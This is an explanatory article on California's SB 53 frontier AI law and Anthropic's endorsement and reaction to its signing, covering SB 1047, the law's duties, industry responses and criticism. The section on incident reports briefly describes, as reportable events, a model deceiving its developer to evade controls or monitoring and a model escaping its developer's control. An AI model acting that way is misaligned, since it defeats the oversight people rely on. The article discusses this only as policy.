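# Anthropic's Statement on the Signing of California's SB 53 (September 2025)

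## What Anthropic had endorsed: from SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a California law that requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote it, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin, in *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), called it the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, had endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing. On the day of the signing, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, welcomed the law in posts on X and in remarks to the press.

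The significance of Anthropic's welcome for SB 53 depends on what the law requires. Those requirements were developed in reaction to SB 1047, a tougher bill that had failed a year earlier.

### SB 1047 and the veto

Wiener's first attempt, SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and took more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis dated 11 September, developers would have had to write safety protocols before training began, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, and hire outside auditors. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A new state Board of Frontier Models would have issued guidance and adjusted the bill's scope. If a model caused death, injury or property damage,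 its developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. The attorney general could also have held developers liable for harm from models under their direct control, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

Anthropic first offered to support this bill only if the legislature amended it, and the legislature adopted many of its amendments, though not all. On 21 August 2024 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was not certain of this. Anthropic (2024) praised the duty to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, and the link between a developer's legal liability and the quality of its plan. It objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, meaning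 state action against a developer before any damage has occurred, and worried that badly designed audits would lose their focus on safety. It also disliked the short deadlines for incident reports, the duty on cloud providers to check their customers, and whistleblower protections that it thought open to abuse.

The same letter contains an argument against a law like SB 53. Anthropic said any frontier AI law needed public safety plans, incentives to make the plans work, and as few needless burdens as possible. It warned that if companies only had to publish their plans, they could declare very weak practices and face "only the very soft incentive of public disapproval". It suggested stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules as a stronger incentive.

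Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, objecting to how it chose which models to regulate. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act.

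### "Trust but verify"

Newsom then asked Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, to study the question. Their working group published its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), on 17 June 2025. The report set out eight principles under the motto "trust but verify" and took no position on any bill. The idea is that developers know the most about their models, so policy should draw on that knowledge and make them publish it, but also give outsiders ways to check what they publish. The report recommended third-party evaluations, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting harmful incidents. It drew on the history of tobacco and oil companies, which had misrepresented what they knew about their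 products' dangers while policy was still open to influence.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations, and the Senate gave the bill final approval on 13 September by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) quotes a joint comment from the group's three leaders, who said the law "moves us towards" their principles but did not say it carries them out in full.

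### SB 53 as signed

The details below follow the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains or starts to train such a model is a frontier developer. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Most of the law's obligations apply to this group.

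The law concerns only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or escaping the control of its developer or user. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

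**Safety frameworks.** A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must explain, among other things, which capabilities the developer treats as dangerous, what it does when a model reaches them, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. The law doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, so each developer chooses its own standard, which the state can then enforce.

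Every frontier developer must publish a **transparency report** when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The basic report need only include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the part outside evaluators played, and the other steps they took under their framework. A system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a new model, satisfies the requirement if it includes this information.

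**Incident reports.** All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must report it within 24 hours to an appropriate police or public safety authority. Most reportable events involve actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. In *What They Are Saying*, Senator Scott Wiener's office called the duty to report such deception a world first. Its example was a developer catching a model, during routine testing, lying about how well the controls meant to stop it from helping with bioweapons are working.

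Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. These summaries and incident reports are confidential, but from 2027 the office must produce an annual anonymised account of the incidents.

**Whistleblowers and penalties.** Frontier developers may not prevent employees who work on critical safety risks from reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public or a breach of the law, or punish them for doing so. Large frontier developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. No frontier developer may make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, although good-faith statements that were reasonable at the time are exempt. A large frontier developer that breaks the publication, honesty or reporting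 rules, or its own framework, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can sue to collect. The penalty clause mentions no other kind of developer. SB 53 also creates no new liability for harm caused by AI systems, as Wiener's office pointed out. Anthropic had praised that part of SB 1047 as an incentive.

SB 53 allows developers to meet its incident-reporting requirements by following a federal standard. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, even if it doesn't require reports to California. Once a developer declares that it will follow the designated standard, California treats it as compliant with the state's incident-reporting section for as long as it does so. A developer that then falls short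 of the federal standard violates SB 53. Developers that use this option must still meet California's requirements for a safety framework and transparency reports.

Suppose a company with $600 million in revenue last year releases a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. By then, it must have published a safety framework and be following it. On or before release day, it must also publish a transparency report with the basic facts and the risk summaries. After release, it has 15 days to report any critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in danger, and it must keep sending the state its summaries on internal use. If it skips a test promised in its framework, the attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

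If the same company had revenue of $400 million, it would have to publish only the basic transparency report for the same model. It would still have to report incidents, avoid false statements about catastrophic risk and not retaliate against whistleblowers. It would not need a framework, risk summaries or an anonymous reporting channel, and the $1 million penalty would not apply to it. However, it would count as a large developer if a parent company brought the combined revenue above $500 million.

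### What the late amendments took out

The bill was stronger in July. An earlier analysis by the same committee, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) of 16 July, includes amendments that Wiener had accepted by then. Many of them were no longer in the 5 September version. Accounts that mention a $10 million maximum penalty or audits from 2030 describe the July text.

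| Subject | July 2025 | As signed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest penalty | $10 million, for a repeated and knowing violation that endangered life or created a catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold | $100 million | $500 million for the fullest duties |
| Changes to who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends, legislature decides |
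| Risk assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) | Always reportable | Reportable if death or bodily injury results |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on critical safety risks |

The final law lowered the maximum penalty for the worst repeat offenders but, at least on paper, raised it for minor lapses. Under the July text, a harmless, unknowing breach, such as a late report, carried a fine of at most $10,000, and a first offender had 30 days to fix it. The final law has no such grace period and sets a single ceiling of $1 million, although the fine must reflect the severity of the violation. In September, business groups complained that a paperwork error could bring a $1 million fine.

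Losing the audits matters more, because they were the main support for the "verify" half. The committee had argued in July that the public should not expect developers to assess themselves without independent oversight. It had answered the main objection, that few qualified AI auditors existed, by delaying the requirement until 2030. As signed, SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but not to hire any.

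The revenue threshold also fits poorly with the reasoning behind the veto. Newsom had rejected SB 1047 for covering only large, expensive models, and the working group had cautioned against thresholds based on company size, citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek as a small firm with an influential model. SB 53 kept the compute threshold and added a test of company size. It differed from the vetoed bill mainly in how much it required of the companies it covered.

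### The endorsement of 8 September 2025

Anthropic had been arguing for a law of this kind since July, when it published *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). The proposal would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, and would ban them from lying about their compliance. It suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, which the committee cited when it added that figure to the bill. The final threshold is five times as high, so SB 53 applies in full to fewer companies than Anthropic's proposal might have.

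The endorsement came three days after the September amendments. Anthropic (2025) presented SB 53 as the working group's "trust but verify" put into practice, through disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. (Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, has since agreed to join Anthropic as its first chief global affairs officer.)

Its first argument was that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". Anthropic already had a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, and published system cards. It said Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. This is a good argument that the law was workable, but a weaker argument that it would make anyone safer, since a rule that the main developers already satisfy changes their conduct only if they would otherwise have stopped following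 those practices.

Anthropic argued that as models grew more powerful, competition could push developers to cut back their safety work and publish less about it, and that a legal duty would put every large developer under the same rule. This reasoning holds for disclosure, because a company can no longer gain an edge by publishing nothing. It is weaker for safety itself, because a developer under competitive pressure can still loosen its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The main restraint is then embarrassment, the soft incentive Anthropic had called insufficient in 2024. In a later announcement, Anthropic wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" given how fast the most powerful models were advancing.

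Anthropic said it would prefer national rules to a patchwork of differing state laws, but it backed the state bill because "powerful AI advancements won’t wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei had made the same argument in his 2024 letter, writing that these risks might in theory belong with the federal government but that Congress probably would not act in time.

Anthropic also asked for three improvements. It accepted the threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests, evaluations and safeguards, and regulators to have the power to update the rules as the technology changed. The July text had gone further on all three. It let the attorney general redefine which developers were covered and required those developers to publish the reasoning behind their test results.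 Anthropic was in effect asking the legislature to restore some of what it had just removed, though not the audits.

The law added little to what Anthropic already did. The new burdens were mostly the regular summaries to the state, the incident deadlines and legal exposure for false statements or broken commitments. Anthropic reported that its run-rate revenue, meaning current sales projected over a full year, had passed $5 billion by August 2025. At that pace, the maximum penalty for one violation equals less than two hours of sales. Competitors that published less had more to change, so the law may have helped Anthropic slightly. The endorsement is therefore weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a law that placed a heavy burden on it. SB 1047 was closer to such a law, and Anthropic took a hedged position on it. Anthropic did give up the option of quietly ending its disclosures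 in 2025, an option it had argued in July that no large developer should keep.

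## What Anthropic said on 29 September 2025

Anthropic's response to the signing consisted of a few sentences from Jack Clark. He posted some on X and gave others to reporters in a written statement, and several outlets quoted different parts of it. Axios added his words to *Newsom signs major California AI bill* in an update. Anthropic seems to have published nothing about the signing on its own site. Its next post there about SB 53, on 19 December, was about complying with the law. In its press release on the signing, the Office of the Governor of California quoted Newsom, Wiener and the working group's three leaders, but no company.

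### Clark's claims

On X, Clark applauded Newsom for signing the bill and said its transparency rules would bring "better data about these systems and the companies building them", as Nolan reported in *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (2025). Clark said this would help "us all", which is only partly right, because the confidential incident reports and summaries of internal use may well hold more informative data than the documents developers must publish. The law also sets no common tests, so readers may struggle to compare companies' reports.

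In July, Anthropic had written that people disagreed about whether and when AI could pose catastrophic risks, and that disclosure could help policymakers judge whether they needed further rules. In June 2026, Amodei described the company's 2025 position similarly, as transparency first, followed by laws aimed at whichever risks the evidence revealed. Clark did not present SB 53 as a first step in the remarks that reporters quoted.

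KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* has the longest version of Clark's written statement. In it, he said he was proud to have worked with Wiener to "help bring industry to the table" and develop "practical safeguards that create ...". He predicted that these safeguards would "keep everyone safer" as AI capabilities accelerated.

The part about industry is a little generous. KQED described Anthropic as the first major developer to endorse the bill, and Axios described it as the only one to support the bill publicly. Anthropic gave Wiener the open support of a large developer, which he had lacked in 2024, but it is hard to tell how much this influenced the others. "Real accountability" is also a strong phrase for a law with one enforcer, a $1 million cap per violation and no required audit. Still, before SB 53 a developer could break its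 own published safety commitments without breaking any law written to enforce them.

The Hill quoted a different sentence, in which Clark said SB 53 "establishes meaningful transparency requirements" for frontier developers "without imposing prescriptive technical mandates". This is accurate, since the law lets each developer choose its own standard. Anthropic said in July that it preferred this approach because evaluation methods "become outdated within months".

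Reporters most often quoted Clark's sentence about federal standards. KQED, The Hill, Axios and the Associated Press all quoted him as saying that "federal standards remain essential to avoid a patchwork of state regulations", but that California had created "a strong framework". The Associated Press, in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures* (2025), also paraphrased Anthropic as saying that the law makes official what many companies already do voluntarily. This was the main argument of the September endorsement, but Clark's quoted words do not include it.

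According to an aggregator's copy of his thread on X, Clark also called SB 53 a "powerful example for other states and Congress". None of the news reports above includes the phrase, so it deserves less weight than the rest. It is consistent with Anthropic's conduct, since the company had designed its July proposal for both state and federal use and, according to Amodei, later supported similar laws in New York and Illinois.

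### What had changed since 8 September

Clark reused much of the early September endorsement, repeating the phrase "prescriptive technical mandates" and the worry about a "patchwork of state regulations". Clark also changed "strong regulatory foundation" to "strong framework". The promise of better data was new, at least in that form, and so was the credit Anthropic took for bringing in the rest of the industry.

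Anthropic's argument about federal rules shifted slightly. In its endorsement, Anthropic said it preferred federal rules, then explained why it was backing a state bill anyway. In the sentence that most outlets quoted on 29 September, it called federal standards "essential" and left out that explanation. Perhaps Clark saw less need to defend a state bill once it was law. But a supporter of federal preemption could have written the first half of the quoted sentence, taken alone.

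In the remarks that reporters quoted, Clark also did not mention the three improvements Anthropic had asked for. One of them, giving regulators the power to update the rules, was meant to "maintain the right balance between safety and innovation". Clark now credited California with a framework that already balanced the two, which was similar to what Newsom said that day.

The statement's omission of the law's defects is weak evidence that Anthropic had dropped its requests, because congratulatory messages don't usually list defects. The omission matters more if SB 53 was meant to be an example, since a legislature that copied the law as it stood would also copy its gaps.

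### Preemption as it stood that day

Congress can preempt state AI laws by setting a national rule to replace them, or by banning state regulation and setting no national rule. The fight in summer 2025 was over the second approach.

Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested a moratorium on state AI regulation at a hearing in May. Republicans then tried to put a ten-year moratorium into President Trump's tax and spending bill. They later changed it so that only states that held back from regulating AI could get certain subsidies for broadband or AI infrastructure, according to Brown and O'Brien's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (2025). Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said $42 billion in broadband money was at stake, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes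 AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Opponents included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general.

In the last days Cruz offered Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, a shorter, five-year ban that exempted laws protecting children and performers. Blackburn backed out of the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole provision. The Senate adopted it before dawn on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz voted to strike the ban once his compromise had failed. Jim Steyer of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, who opposed the ban, said that hours earlier the ban had looked as though it might survive.

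Anthropic had opposed the moratorium on 5 June in a New York Times opinion piece by Amodei. He understood the motives behind it but called it "far too blunt an instrument", as quoted in The Verge's *Anthropic's CEO wrote an op-ed against the proposed 10-year moratorium*. Without a federal plan, he argued, it would bring "the worst of both worlds", because states would be unable to act and there would be no national policy to fall back on. He thought AI systems could fundamentally change the world within two years and that "in 10 years, all bets are off" (Fortune, 2025). He asked Congress for a national transparency standard instead. He was therefore objecting to preempting state rules without a federal replacement, and his argument left room for a federal law that displaced those rules and did the same job.

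No federal law preempted SB 53 when Newsom signed it. *Governor Newsom Signs Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Law* (2025), from Wiener's office, presented the act as building on the 99–1 vote in July. But The Hill's report on the signing said Republicans were increasingly pushing to preempt state AI laws, so that vote may not have settled the matter.

### Anthropic's July proposal beside SB 53

On 7 July, six days after the Senate vote, Anthropic outlined a standard that could be used at the federal, state or international level. Axios (2025) described mandatory transparency as a light-touch approach, at a time when the Trump administration had no interest in strict rules. The table compares the points in Anthropic's announcement with the law that Newsom signed.

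| Point | Anthropic, July 2025 | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | The largest, by a mix of computing power, computing cost, test performance, revenue and research spending | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue |
| Example cutoffs | About $100 million in annual revenue, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | Revenue only |
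| Risks | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; harm from misaligned autonomous models | Similar, plus cyberattacks and serious crimes by models without meaningful human oversight |
| Safety framework | Public, with the developer certifying its own compliance | Public, and the developer must follow it |
| Report on each model | System card at deployment, with updates after substantial revisions | Transparency report for each new or substantially modified model |
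| False statements | Illegal to lie about compliance with the framework | Illegal to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk |
| Whistleblowers | Existing protections, which the ban on lying would bring into play | New protections, plus an anonymous channel at large developers |
| Incident reports | Not listed | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Risk from internal use | No separate report listed | Regular confidential summaries to the state |
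| Updates | Periodic review of the thresholds | Yearly recommendations to the legislature |

SB 53 and Anthropic's July announcement both include a public framework, a public report on each model and a penalty for dishonesty, so Anthropic was partly praising its own design. The company also endorsed duties that it had not listed in July, because the law requires more of large developers, mainly incident reports and summaries on internal use.

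SB 53 covers fewer developers than Anthropic's example figures would. Under those figures, a young developer that spends $2 billion a year on research, trains a model above the threshold and has almost no revenue could be covered because of its spending alone. Under SB 53, it would not owe a safety framework until its revenue passed $500 million. Anthropic kept the spending test in the policy framework it published the following June (Anthropic, 2026), under which a developer qualifies through either $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending.

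### Newsom's terms for a federal law

Newsom dealt with preemption more directly than Clark did. *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025) presented the law as a blueprint for use beyond California, "especially in the absence of a comprehensive federal AI policy framework". Newsom wrote that if the federal government adopted national standards that "maintain or exceed the protections in this bill", further action would be necessary to align state and federal rules so that businesses did not face duplicate or conflicting requirements. He cited the federal route for incident reporting as SB 53's contribution to that alignment. For anything beyond that, he asked the legislature to watch for federal standards and align state law with them while keeping "the high bar established by SB 53".

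Newsom's offer was conditional. California would make room for a federal law at least as protective as its own, but he promised nothing for a weaker one. He had limited power to enforce this condition, because a federal statute that expressly preempted SB 53 would displace it even if California thought the replacement was too weak. California's existing route for accommodating federal law also covers only incident reports.

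### Could other states follow without a patchwork?

Clark warned against a patchwork of state rules and, if the copy of his thread is accurate, presented SB 53 as a model for other states. SB 53 was the first state frontier safety law, so no patchwork existed yet, and any would come from the states that followed its example. Whether his two aims conflict depends on what those states pass and how Congress responds.

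If states pass nearly the same law, there is little conflict. Disclosure rules are unusually easy to duplicate, because a developer that posts its framework online for California has posted it for everyone. A second state with the same text would gain its own power to sue, and perhaps its own incident reports, with little extra burden on the company. A company could also handle small differences in strictness. If one state wanted incident reports in 15 days and another in five, it could send both within five. Differences in kind are harder to handle, because two definitions of an incident would require two procedures, and a company could not obey both a state that required it to publish something and a state that required it to keep the same thing confidential.

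State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, used the California signing to press their own state to act in a joint statement (Gounardes and Bores, 2025). Their bill already resembled SB 53. A week later, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, pointed out that New York's governor can ask for amendments to bills that reach her desk. She could therefore bring the two laws closer together, which would help answer the criticism that state laws create a patchwork of rules.

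To avoid a patchwork of laws, as Anthropic wanted, similar laws also have to stay similar. That conflicts with its request in September for regulators who could update the rules as the technology changed. A regulator with that power can keep a law current, but ten such regulators would produce a patchwork unless they coordinated their updates.

The aims can also be reconciled if state laws are mainly a way to get Congress to act. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research institute, expected that if more states followed California, pressure would grow on Washington to pass AI safety laws and reduce the overlap. Anthropic could then accept some overlap for a few years, if Congress went on to turn something like SB 53 into national law. Tran (2025), in *Governing Frontier AI*, likewise saw the act as a possible blueprint for a coherent national framework.

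But Congress could respond to this pressure in different ways. Supporters of the moratorium had argued that a patchwork of state laws was holding back American AI companies, and every new state law gives them another example. The result could be a ban on state laws with no federal standard to replace them, which Amodei had opposed in June. A federal transparency law that displaced SB 53 but dropped, say, its incident reports would be a harder case for Anthropic, because it would create the national standard the company had asked for but provide less protection than California already had. Clark did not set a minimum for a federal law in the remarks that the press quoted, although Newsom had said he would accept nothing weaker than SB 53's protections.

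## How other developers, investors and critics reacted

OpenAI had a more definite proposal than Anthropic for fitting California's rules to federal ones. In a letter to Newsom on 11 August 2025, seven weeks before the signing, its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, asked California to count a frontier developer as compliant with state requirements if it signed a parallel framework, such as the EU's Code of Practice for AI models, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). The letter did not name SB 53, but it was about state rules on frontier model safety, such as those in SB 53.

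OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the EU code. It had also agreed to work with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to test its models for capabilities that matter to national security. Under Lehane's proposal, it would therefore have complied with California's rules almost at once. Lehane argued that the EU code already required much of what California was considering, and that federal agencies could run tests that a state could not, because the tests needed sensitive information and security expertise. He also wanted California to exempt smaller developers, and warned against creating an AI version of the state's environmental review law. OpenAI (2025) said in a post about the letter that this law had made it dramatically harder to build housing.

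The point about duplication is reasonable, but compliance would have depended on a developer signing something, and the letter set no minimum for what a federal agreement had to contain. A company could have met California's requirements with a confidential testing agreement, without publishing anything.

The legislature adopted a much narrower provision, which created a federal route for incident reports only and gave no credit for signing the EU code. OpenAI still welcomed the result. Nolan reported that the company was "pleased to see" that California had created "a critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", which is a generous description of the provision.

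Meta's spokesperson, Christopher Sgro, said the company supported balanced AI regulation and called the law "a positive step in that direction". But in August, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had pledged $200 million to two super PACs set up to elect politicians friendly to AI, according to The New York Times' *California governor signs sweeping AI law* (2025). Brian Rice, Meta's vice president of public policy, said while announcing a new super PAC that "Sacramento's regulatory environment could stifle innovation", according to NBC News' *California bill regulating top AI companies signed into law*. Perhaps Meta thought SB 53 mild enough to accept, or saw nothing to gain from attacking a law that Newsom had already signed.

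The San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Google had taken no public position on the bill. No statement by Google, Microsoft or xAI about the signing has been found.

### Who supported the bill, and who opposed it

Press accounts disagree about whether other developers supported SB 53. Axios called Anthropic the only major AI company to support the bill publicly, while KQED wrote that other developers "got behind Wiener's effort". Politico's *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* described the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with companies like OpenAI and Meta. GovTech counted both among the bill's most vocal opponents, and some headlines added Google to the list.

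Most of the disagreement comes from mixing up the bill's official list of supporters and opponents with what the companies said and did elsewhere. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published that list on 11 September.

| Developer | Registered position | Conduct before the signing | Reaction afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Support | Endorsed the bill | Welcomed the law |
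| OpenAI | None | Asked Newsom to accept federal or EU commitments instead | Welcomed the federal route |
| Meta | None | Funded a campaign against state AI regulation | Called the law a positive step |
| Google | None | Took no position on the bill, but wanted Congress to block a patchwork | None known |
| Microsoft | None | No known statement on the bill | None known |
| xAI | None | No known statement on the bill | None known |

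Axios was right about public support. KQED made a broader claim, but its only evidence was a statement Meta made after the signing, which shows that Meta accepted the law, not that it helped pass it.

Reports of opposition are harder to judge because much of it came through trade groups. Gizmodo's *California Lawmakers Once Again Challenge Newsom's Tech Ties With AI Bill* reported that the Consumer Technology Association and the Chamber of Progress, whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, both opposed the bill. Lima-Strong's *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law* (2025) reported that the Chamber of Progress and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) called on Newsom to veto it. A company can oppose a bill through a trade group without doing so under its own name, but a group's position doesn't prove that every member shares it. OpenAI and Meta clearly wanted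 less state regulation, but it is much less clear whether either lobbied directly against SB 53, and for which changes.

### Startups and the patchwork

Collin McCune, head of government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, conceded that SB 53 included "some thoughtful provisions" for startups. He objected that it regulated how developers build the technology and so risked "squeezing out startups, slowing innovation, and entrenching the biggest players". He also saw it as a precedent for 50 state compliance regimes that startups could not afford to navigate. David Grossman of the Consumer Technology Association made the same point to The New York Times, describing a "slippery slope" from California to New York and then Texas.

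Thomas Woodside, co-founder of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, called the worry about startups "overblown". He told Nolan that the law reaches only companies that train models with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of computing power, which a tiny startup can't buy. A startup that could afford it would still owe only the lighter duties until its revenue passed $500 million.

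Woodside has the better argument about SB 53 itself. His reply doesn't address McCune's worry about the other 49 states, where a startup that California exempts might not be exempt under a differently worded law. But that is more a reason to object to such a law, or to want a federal one, than to object to California's.

In a joint letter, three other business groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet, argued that SB 53 should focus on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, because small developers can build dangerous models too. Extending the bill's requirements to more small developers would have worsened the problem McCune raised.

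In the letter, the groups also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, and for a more flexible deadline for incident reports, because a company may not know all the facts within 15 days. They wanted the original developer's duties to end once an unaffiliated company had substantially modified its model. They also feared that criminals or foreign governments would steal the summaries of risks from internal use.

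The bill already addressed some of these concerns. A developer can amend an incident report when it learns more, and the Office of Emergency Services must restrict summaries of catastrophic risk from developers' internal use of their models to staff with a specific need to see them.

### The Commerce Clause argument

Andreessen Horowitz also has a constitutional argument against state AI laws. The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce between the states. Courts have inferred that this power also limits state laws, even where Congress has not legislated, a doctrine called the dormant Commerce Clause. Four weeks before the signing, the firm's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) explained how a challenge might go.

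Under *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), a court can strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. A court may also object if the law controls conduct wholly outside the state, although some commentators think this is now only one factor in the *Pike* test. Perault and Ramaswamy argued that several state proposals were vulnerable on both grounds. They wrote that a startup in Seattle can't easily keep its model out of New York, and can't pass compliance costs on to customers as a large company can. Their examples included New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A panel of appellate lawyers convened by a16z also discussed SB 53 in the firm's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*.

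SB 53 looks hard to attack this way. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, even though the dissenting justices pointed to costs of $290 million to $348 million. SB 53 mostly requires a few very large companies, nearly all with headquarters in California, to publish documents and send reports. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) of Andreessen Horowitz later wrote in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh such costs and benefits well. That lack of data hurts the challenger, who normally has to show that a burden is clearly excessive.

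A free speech challenge might be more dangerous to SB 53, which is mainly a disclosure law. Perault and Ramaswamy noted that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, had found that some disclosure rules for social media companies burden free speech.

### The case that the law is too weak

Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, called SB 53 "a step forward" but said it needed "actual transparency", stronger minimum risk thresholds and technically robust third-party evaluations. He also considered its penalties weak, even compared with those in the EU's AI Act. Ars Technica, in *California’s newly signed AI law* (2025), also stressed that companies must disclose their safety practices but don't have to run any particular test. These are fair descriptions of the law, and Anthropic's request for more detail about tests overlaps with Brundage's.

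The missing audits matter more because developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer must describe and justify what it removes and keep the full text for five years. But the law gives the state no authority to review the redactions, the San Francisco Public Press reported, whereas SB 1047 would have let the attorney general see the unredacted plans. Outsiders therefore have only the developer's explanation to judge whether it hid something embarrassing.

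The Public Press also divided the $1 million maximum penalty by 50 deaths to get $20,000 per life. That figure is misleading because the penalty is for breaking the act's rules, not for causing the deaths.

In December 2025, the San Francisco Public Press published a more damaging report, comparing SB 53's whistleblower protections with those in federal laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways. The federal laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard, even if no one has been hurt yet. SB 53's new protection covers only employees in safety roles, leaving out contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry. Outside evaluators have no protection either, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*.

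But the Public Press went too far in saying that SB 53 protects people only after harm has occurred. The act also protects reports of danger from a catastrophic risk, which by definition hasn't happened yet. California's general labor code already gave employees in other jobs some protection for reporting violations of law. The remaining gap is for contractors, and for employees outside safety roles who see something dangerous but legal, or something that might kill ten people but not fifty.

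Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, another sponsor, defended narrowing the protections. He told the Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team about trade secrets and bad publicity, and that people might have used very broad protections unfairly. Some early supporters were not persuaded. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said that if SB 53 were California's only AI safety law, it would be "nowhere near good enough".

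### David Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

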